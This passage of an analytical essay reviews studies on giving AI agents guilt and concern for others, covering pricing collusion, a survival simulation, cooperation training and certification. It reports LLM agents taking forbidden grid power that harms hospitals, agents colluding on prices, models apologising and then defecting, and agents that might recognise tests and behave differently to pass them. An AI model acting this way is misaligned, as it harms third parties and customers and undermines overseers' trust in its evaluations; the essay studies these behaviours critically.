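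| Car and fellow passenger | People | GPT-4o | Selfish agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves the most lives; relative | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves the most lives; coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Protects its passengers; relative | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Protects its passengers; coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues interpret the selfish agent's reluctance when a relative is on board as self-interest responding to the stakes. But the agent itself dies in both cases, and a selfish buyer would want the car that protects its passengers, which this agent rejected completely. The reported spread is also the largest possible for an average of 20, which means the agent answered 100 in 40 of the 200 sessions and 0 in the rest. It seems to have given one of two stock answers each time rather than weighing the risks.

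The moral agent's responses vary little across passengers, which is consistent with a universal rule, but GPT-4o's responses were nearly as stable before any training. Chen and colleagues write that the moral agent matches human moral judgements more closely than the other two do. It is closer, by a few points at most, when people rate what a car carrying a relative or coworker should do. Untrained GPT-4o is closer on the corresponding ratings for a car with one passenger.

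In the pricing test, two copies of the same agent sold competing products for 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its price alone, was $1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, was $1.93. One set of instructions told the agents to avoid anything that undermines profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and stated that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. The table gives average prices over the last 20 rounds and how far each lies from the competitive price towards the monopoly price.

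| Pair of agents | Told to protect profits | Told to experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | $1.84 (81%) | $1.53 (12%) |
| Selfish | $1.73 (56%) | $1.48 (0%) |
| Moral | $1.64 (37%) | $1.44 (8% below competitive) |

The policy paper describes the same test differently. According to Chen and colleagues, untrained GPT-4o at times priced above the monopoly level and the selfish agent "settles at monopoly pricing". In the February 2026 version of the study, prices did not exceed the monopoly level, and the selfish agent's average was only a little over halfway to it. The policy paper may be using results from an earlier version, as with the estimates for GPT-4o. Its statement that the moral agent "resists stable collusion" is also too favorable, since that agent still charged well above the competitive price when told to protect profits. Each average comes from only three runs.

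A more serious difficulty is that Homo moralis preferences predict higher prices. A seller who asks only what she would earn if both sellers charged her price will choose the monopoly price, because it maximizes their joint profit. The formula contains only her own payoff, so it gives no weight to customers. With the demand function in this test, two sellers with κ = 0.5 would each charge about $1.71 whichever instructions they had. The moral agents charged less than that, and less than the selfish agents. Lu and colleagues consider the low prices consistent with Kantian preferences, but that would require a version of the seller's question that includes buyers. More probably, the phrase "the right thing to do" in the training examples led GPT-4o to draw on its existing associations with fair prices. One could test this by replacing the phrase with a neutral name for the same calculation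 and retraining the model. If the agent has learned the formula, its prices should rise towards $1.71.

The safety results are the most striking and the hardest to interpret. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, the fine-tuned model scored 0.84 out of 1 for safety, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o and 0.88 for OpenAI's o1. The score is based on the most effective tenth of the disguises for each of 100 requests. The model also fully answered 96 percent of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 92 percent. Its accuracy on short factual questions barely changed. Chen and colleagues report that, on a test of social bias, accuracy on questions with a clear answer rose from 0.72 to 0.97.

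Lu and colleagues report that a model fine-tuned on 400 Prisoner's Dilemmas became better at resisting jailbreaks, but they report only one fine-tuned model and don't say whether it was the selfish or the moral one. Chen and colleagues credit the moral one. Without the other agent's score, nobody can tell whether the moral content mattered. Training on any careful step-by-step reasoning, or learning to state a goal before answering, might have had the same effect. Running the selfish agent and a model trained on 400 arithmetic problems through the same benchmark would mostly settle the question.

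### A running guilt signal

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) gave a language model a signal to read and did not change its weights. In their simulation, four copies of the model have to survive 13 turns, and each uses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery or give power to one another. They can also take ten units at once from a grid, but their instructions include a warning that it supplies hospitals and homes. Taking power from the grid is forbidden because it harms people.

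Across the 570 runs, models differed widely in how often they used the grid, but almost none shared power. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B used it an average of 31 times per run when power was scarce, and still used it 20 times when every agent had enough to survive without it.

Mohammadi and Yavari then gave two of the worst offenders a guilt level, called cortisol, that rises each time the agent takes power from the grid. Once it passes a threshold, the agent's next input includes a sentence saying that it feels strong guilt and an impulse to put things right. A second level, called endorphin, rises when the agent shares power or spends time with the others. Another version also records each episode of guilt in the agent's memory. The comparison group had the same moral and emotional directives in its instructions from the start, but no continuously updated signal.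 The table gives uses of the forbidden grid per 100 turns that an agent was alive.

| Model and power supply | No guilt | Guilt described in the instructions | Running signal | Running signal and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | 69 | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, moderate | 65 | 14 | 13 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, plentiful | 47 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, scarce | 60 | 40 | 13 | 8 |
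| Qwen 2.5 72B, moderate | 53 | 11 | 11 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, plentiful | 37 | 3 | 7 | 2 |

Mohammadi and Yavari conclude that the signal works far better than instructions, but this is true only of Qwen under scarcity, the case they cite. In the other five rows, instructions alone did about as well as the signal or better. Adding memory helped in every case, although Gemini still did best with instructions alone when power was plentiful.

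They do offer a plausible reason why timing could matter. Some agents that had read about guilt in advance planned to take the power, accepting guilt in exchange for it, and make amends later. An agent that receives a signal only after the act can't factor it into its first such plan, but could factor it into later ones once it has learned what follows.

This signal resembles the guilt level of Pereira and colleagues' agents, but it does not reduce an agent's payoff as guilt does in their model. It is a sentence that changes behaviour only if the model acts on it. Agents with the signal apologised, invited others to talk and gave away power. Mohammadi and Yavari stress that nobody had told them to, but a sentence reporting an impulse to rectify a mistake comes very close to an instruction.

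Since no training took place, the agents can't have acquired a lasting preference, and they were probably responding to the wording. An experimenter could easily check this by showing the guilt sentence after a harmless action, such as drawing on the shared battery. If a model still apologised and handed over power, it would be following the sentence. The experimenter could also report only that cortisol is high, without mentioning guilt or repair. If the agents still held back from the grid, they would at least be connecting the signal with what they had done.

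### One cooperative agent among others

All of these methods change the agent that is supposed to behave better. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether one trained agent could change how the others behave. Their agents play the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. In each of ten rounds, each team's members argue in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the rounds count three, five and ten times as much.

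Hsing and colleagues had Kimi-K2, a large and unusually cooperative model, play 10,000 simulated games and explain its choices persuasively. They kept the games in which it cooperated and gave principled reasons, then fine-tuned the much smaller Qwen3-14B to imitate those responses. No part of this procedure corresponds to guilt in any of the three senses, or to a utility function.

On stories the trained agent had not seen, teams without it cooperated 24.8 percent of the time. Teams with one trained agent and four ordinary ones cooperated 62.2 percent of the time, and teams of five trained agents did so 95.6 percent of the time. Kimi-K2 itself, in the same position, persuaded its teammates less well than the trained agent did. But the effect of a single trained agent varied widely between stories. In a later run, it raised cooperation from 38 to 80 percent in a dispute over computer chips,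 but only from 32 to 36 percent in a trade war.

This study has much better controls than the others. Fine-tuning the same model on general reasoning problems had little effect, since a team of five such agents cooperated only 31 percent of the time. When the trained agents could announce their vote but not argue for it, cooperation fell from 62 to 38 percent with one trained agent and from 98 to 50 percent with four. The second drop is harder to explain because four agents can outvote the fifth. If the 50 percent figure describes their own team, being unable to argue must have changed how the trained agents voted as well as how much they influenced others.

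Some of the effect lasted after the trained agents were removed. Teams that had included three trained agents cooperated 82.5 percent of the time once ordinary agents replaced those three, down from 100 percent. Hsing and colleagues point out that the newcomers could still see how earlier rounds had gone, so they may have been following precedent. The method can also reduce cooperation, as when an agent trained to argue for defection lowered it among Llama 3.1 agents from 62 to 13 percent.

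Hsing and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to a different game, Sugarscape, which simulates 100 agents that need both sugar and spice and have to trade to survive. They told all the agents to exploit others. The trained agents still completed 91.5 percent of their trades, compared with 21.6 percent for untrained ones, and 85 percent avoided starvation, compared with 13 percent. This is strong evidence that the trained agents were not just responding to wording, since they cooperated despite being told to exploit others. It is weaker evidence that they were concerned for others, since a selfish agent that understood the game would also keep its bargains if that was how to stay alive.

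The trained agent appears to have learned a general rule in favour of cooperating, along with the skill to argue for it. The training data almost guaranteed this, because Hsing and colleagues removed examples whose reasoning relied on results or retaliation. A team that follows such a rule against an opponent that always defects finishes with −150 points. To test whether the agent also has a preference behind the rule, they could keep the payoffs but present the teams as two firms that cooperate by keeping prices high. An agent that cared about everyone affected would hesitate because high prices hurt customers, while one that had only learned to argue for cooperation would persuade its team to form a cartel.

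## How much concern for others should a designer build in?

Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o towards a κ of 0.5, but their method gives no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.1 or 1. Economists have similarly asked how much guilt a society should choose for its members to feel, if it could decide. The answer depends on drawbacks that may not apply to machines. Whether they are people or machines, two agents who both care about a third person can also leave that person worse off.

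### The right amount of guilt for people

Kaplow and Shavell (2007), in *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior*, imagine a planner who decides which acts make people feel guilty, and how strongly, to maximise total welfare. Guilt here is a fixed loss of utility from committing a certain kind of act. It resembles guilt that lowers an agent's payoff after defection, except that people foresee it. The planner can also instil virtue, a fixed gain in utility from not committing the act. A person who would gain u from an act commits it only if u exceeds guilt and virtue combined. If the act causes harm h to others, it is worth committing only if u exceeds h.

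*Moral Rules and the Moral Sentiments* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001), a longer version of the article, shows that if the planner could set guilt separately for every act, nobody would ever feel it. Each act worth preventing would carry just enough guilt to prevent it, and every other act would carry none. The guilt needed to prevent an act equals the person's own gain from it, however large the harm.

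Real guilt is much less precise. Parents teach children that lying is wrong without teaching them which lies do more harm than good. People often lack the information to judge a particular lie, and they would be tempted to find excuses if they had to judge each one. The planner therefore has to attach one level of guilt to a whole class of acts, including some that are worth committing. Guilt also hurts people who commit the act anyway, takes effort to instil, and loses its force if people feel it too often.

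Suppose one rule covers ten equally likely situations, and the act does 10 units of harm in each. The table shows total welfare, which is people's gains minus the harm done and the guilt they feel, for three illustrative sets of gains. The totals exclude the effort of instilling guilt.

| Guilt attached to the act | Eight acts gain 4, two gain 30 | Two acts gain 4, eight gain 30 | Eight acts gain 4, two gain 11 |
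|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | **148** | −46 |
| 4 | **32** | 128 | −6 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | −18 |
| 11 | 18 | 72 | **0** |

When most of the gains are small, a guilt of 4 is best, although the harm is 10. It prevents the eight acts that aren't worth their harm, and more guilt would only increase the suffering of the two people who rightly go ahead. When most of the gains are large, the best level is zero. A guilt of 4 would prevent two bad acts, which avoids a net loss of 12, but the other eight people would suffer a total of 32 in guilt. In the last column, the best level is above the harm. It prevents two acts that are barely worth committing, which is better than letting people commit them and feel guilty.

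A tax of 10 would be right in all three cases, since somebody else receives the money. Nobody receives the guilt.

The same reasoning explains when to use virtue instead. People who commit the act feel guilt and people who refrain feel virtue, so if the capacity for both is limited, the planner should choose whichever feeling will be rarer. Guilt therefore suits pushing into queues, which few people do, while virtue suits giving away most of one's wealth, because otherwise nearly everyone would feel guilty all the time.

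### Which of these costs a machine has

If a machine feels nothing, its guilt is only a number that affects its choices, and felt guilt can be left out of the calculation. A guilt of 10 then gives 40, 160 and 2 in the table's three columns, and no other level does better. The argument for setting guilt below or above the harm disappears, at least in these examples. It would return if machines could suffer, or if the agent destroyed some of its owner's money as a penance, but not if it paid the money to the victim.

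Lu and colleagues used only 400 examples to instil guilt, but side effects may be a bigger problem than the amount of training required. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which training a model to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated situations, and a 2026 study in which training good traits in one area improved behaviour in many others. They see this as a sign that moral training may carry over usefully, but it also means that a designer can't be sure of changing only the intended behaviour.

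A computer could in principle estimate the harm of each act separately, which would remove the need for broad rules. Language models don't yet do this reliably. GPT-4o cooperated at almost the same rate whatever the payoffs, much like a person who has learned that lying is wrong and doesn't consider how much harm a particular lie would do. Reliance on broad rules is therefore probably the most important drawback for current machines. The limited capacity to feel guilt is the least important, because a penalty in a formula doesn't weaken with use.

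For a machine that doesn't suffer and can judge harm, this suggests setting its guilt equal to the harm it does. Such an agent gives other people's losses the same weight as its own gains. But this rule treats each act separately, and in a game the harm also depends on what the other players do.

### The Samaritan's Curse

In *The Samaritan's Curse* (Basu, 2020), two rich players each choose A, B or C. Their choices also determine the payoff of a poor bystander, who makes no choice. Each cell shows the dollar payoffs of player 1 and player 2, with the bystander's in brackets.

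| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 102, 102 (20) | 80, 120 (4) | 108, 108 (0) |
| Player 1: B | 120, 80 (4) | 104, 104 (6) | 80, 102 (10) |
| Player 1: C | 108, 108 (0) | 102, 80 (10) | 106, 106 (4) |

If the players are selfish, both choose B, and the bystander gets 6. He would get 20 if both chose A, but either player could then gain 18 by switching to B.

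A good Samaritan now persuades each player to value the bystander's dollars as much as their own. The players still ignore each other's payoffs because both are rich. Their utilities are as follows.

| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B | Player 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 122, 122 | 84, 124 | 108, 108 |
| Player 1: B | 124, 84 | 110, 110 | 90, 112 |
| Player 1: C | 108, 108 | 112, 90 | 110, 110 |

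When both choose B, each player wants to switch to C, which costs that player 2 but gives the bystander 4 more. But if both switch, the bystander gets only 4, and neither player can then improve matters alone. Switching to A would leave the bystander with nothing, and switching to B would give the bystander 6 more but cost the player 26. Both players choose C, and each ends up 2 dollars richer than before, while the bystander ends up 2 dollars poorer.

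Basu calls this the only equilibrium, which is true only if neither player randomises. In one equilibrium where both randomise, the bystander averages about 7, slightly more than he got when the players were selfish. The game proves that concern for others can backfire, but Basu leaves open how often such situations arise.

### Adding altruism to one agent at a time

A developer can usually change only its own agent. If only player 1 cares about the bystander, the game has one equilibrium, in which player 1 chooses A with probability 1/4, player 2 chooses A with probability 1/8, and both otherwise choose C. The bystander's average payoff is then 3.25, compared with 6 if neither player cares and 4 if both do. Making the agents care one at a time would therefore leave the bystander worst off after the first change.

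Traffic models have a similar problem. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) shows that congestion can be worse when altruistic traffic, such as benevolent self-driving cars, shares the roads with selfish commuters than when all drivers are selfish. The worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic, and falls to zero as that share approaches 0% or 100%.

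In a simpler model, where each driver uses a single road and delays rise linearly with traffic, altruists improve the worst-case guarantee. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) proves that if a share a of drivers is altruistic, total delay is at most (4 − 2a)/(3 − a) times the lowest possible. This limit is 1.33 times with no altruists, 1.2 with half and 1 when everyone is altruistic. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) examine when altruists are certain to help. A designer therefore needs to know about the network as well as the agent.

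One possible remedy is to give all the agents the same goal, but they can still get stuck at a worse outcome. If both players in Basu's game maximise the sum of all three payoffs, choosing A together gives the highest total, 224, and neither wants to switch. But if they both choose B, the total is 214, and either player would lower it by switching alone.

Basu mainly suggests a rule that people come to regard as moral because everyone follows it. He imagines 100 villagers who dump garbage in two ponds, half of them in each. The fish in a pond die if more than one person dumps there, so no villager can save any fish by acting alone. If a law closes one pond, the villagers may come to see dumping there as wrong and obey the law without enforcement. A designer could give artificial agents a rule such as "choose A" directly, but both players need it. If only player 1 follows the rule, a selfish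 player 2 chooses B, and the bystander gets 4.

The Kantian question also helps. Suppose both players care about the bystander and also ask, with weight κ, what would happen if the other did the same. Once κ exceeds 1/7 (about 0.14), the only equilibrium in which neither randomises is for both to choose A. This threshold is somewhat above the human estimate of 0.10. Without concern for the bystander, the question wouldn't help him, because both players earn more when both choose C than when both choose A.

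### The case for guilt in artificial agents

Han, Pereira and their colleagues argue for giving machines guilt, meaning a penalty that an agent incurs after defecting. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, suggests that designers may include guilt in future artificial agents to align their behaviour with human expectations. His evidence is that guilt helps simulated agents cooperate. Cimpeanu and colleagues compare guilt to debugging because a guilty agent detects its own breach of a norm and corrects its behaviour. Cimpeanu adds in Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?* that people may trust an agent more easily if they feel it thinks as they do.

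A designer who wants cooperation doesn't necessarily need to build in guilt. O'Connor (2019) points out in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* that any psychological trait that causes the cooperative behaviour would fit the evolutionary models equally well. A designer could also program the behaviour directly. Guilt would be useful mainly where an agent is likely to make mistakes and has to repair the damage.

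Social guilt, which an agent feels only if its partner does too, makes the agent harder to exploit. But the agent then has to know whether its partner feels guilty, and software can display guilt without giving anything up. Sarita Rosenstock, who helped develop the apology models, told Science News that for a present-day chatbot, "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry". An AI with harmful goals could pretend to be sorry and then do the same thing again.

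Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested what language models do after they apologise. They told two copies of a model how the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma had ended, let each apologise, and then asked for its next move. In 30 trials with Mistral Large 3, one copy had cooperated, the other had defected, and there was no earlier history. Both copies apologised and then defected in every trial.

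In a second experiment, an apologising agent could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. The table covers the 30 trials per model in which the agent had defected against a cooperator.

| Model | Apologies with payment | Payer then cooperated | Both then cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 18 | 1 |

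Payment predicted cooperation well for GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but poorly for the other two models. Claude and its partner cooperated more often after apologies without payment, in 9 of 16 trials. However, the payments were a weak test of costly apology, because the agents gave up nothing they could have used. Ufeoshi and colleagues showed the agents the adjusted penalties, but the transfers did not affect any later payoff.

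A real payment would be harder to fake, and Rosenstock mentions money as one possible cost. But a rich owner could treat payments as a business expense, and customers may not demand them. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) reviews research which found that an apology with an acknowledgement and an explanation does more for trust than compensation alone. This gives a company a commercial reason to make its chatbot sound sorry.

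Some critics object to any such display. One objection in *Who's Sorry Now* is that an apology requires beliefs and intentions, so a chatbot's output may not be an apology. *Artificial Emotion* (2025) reports concerns that simulated feelings mislead users, can covertly influence their values, and may add human irrationality to machines that work well without it. Most of these objections are to showing guilt, so a designer can avoid them by building in a penalty for doing harm without having the agent say that it feels bad. However, other agents then can't use its guilt to decide whether to trust it.

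### Agents that try to meet expectations

Belief-based guilt can be exploited in a different way, because people can exaggerate what they expect. Suppose an agent has 100 units to divide between two customers, each of whom expects 50. An equal split disappoints nobody. If one customer now convinces the agent that he expects 90, expectations total 140, and the agent must fall short by at least 40. Giving him any amount from 50 to 90 keeps the total shortfall at 40. The agent therefore no longer has a reason to prefer the equal split, and the customer who exaggerated may get more than 50 but won't get less.

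Conversely, the agent can neglect people who expect little of it and feel no guilt. An agent that dislikes disappointing people may also choose a safe option that is worse for them on average. These problems make belief-based guilt a poor general aim for a machine that serves the public, even if it describes some people fairly well.

The best reply is to limit which expectations count. An agent could respond only to expectations it created by making a promise, which is where the evidence for guilt in people is strongest. Alternatively, it could consider what people are entitled to instead of what they expect, but then somebody has to decide what that is.

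### Certifying an agent's preferences

Chen and colleagues propose measuring how an agent weighs other people's interests before anyone relies on it. An independent evaluator would have the agent play games related to its job, with varying payoffs and descriptions. For example, a pricing agent would compete with a simulated rival, and an agent that manages other people's money would play trust games. The evaluator would then estimate the agent's utility function and check whether it predicts the agent's behaviour in new situations.

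The certificate would cover one version of the model with particular instructions, tools and powers, and would lapse if any of these changed. Developers would not have to publish their code. In return for disclosure and testing, courts would presume that a certified developer had not been negligent, unless someone proved otherwise. A stricter system would require insurance for high-impact agents, giving insurers a reason to demand certificates.

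Judging agents by their choices is a better answer to easy apologies than asking agents to give up more when they apologise. But developers could train agents to do well in the tests. Chen and colleagues reply that evaluators can draw on an enormous number of payoffs and settings, and can spot an agent that plays fair whatever the payoffs. They also would treat software that recognises a test as the law treats devices that cheat on car emissions tests. That would deter some developers, but an agent that weighs payoffs sensibly whenever it recognises an experiment, and ignores them elsewhere, could still pass.

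Limiting the certificate to particular instructions is sensible because a few words can greatly change how an agent behaves. Lu and colleagues' selfish agent, for example, shared far more often when its instructions described its identity and goals. A certificate for this agent would describe its behaviour under one set of instructions more than a settled preference.

Testing agents separately would also miss the Samaritan's Curse, because both players could be correctly certified as fully concerned about the bystander and still leave him worse off. Chen and colleagues do include simulations with several agents, and cite the 2010 flash crash, in which automated trading systems together caused a market collapse that nobody intended. These simulations may matter more than the estimated parameters.

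Someone also has to decide how much concern for others an agent must show to pass. The human average is an obvious benchmark, but it may not be a good one, because it is a product of evolution and upbringing. Kaplow and Shavell point out that evolution favours survival over welfare, and that parents and religious organisations may teach whatever benefits their own members. O'Connor lists bias towards one's own group, which few designers would want in a public service, among the traits that probably evolved to regulate helping.

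Chen and colleagues want the choice to be visible, so that a public board can set different standards for different uses. They don't claim that the human level is right, or that Kantian reasoning is the true morality. Han's argument doesn't depend on guilt being natural either, since he recommends it for the cooperation it produces. But then it matters who benefits from the cooperation. Two pricing agents that felt guilty about undercutting each other would cooperate very well, and their customers would pay higher prices.
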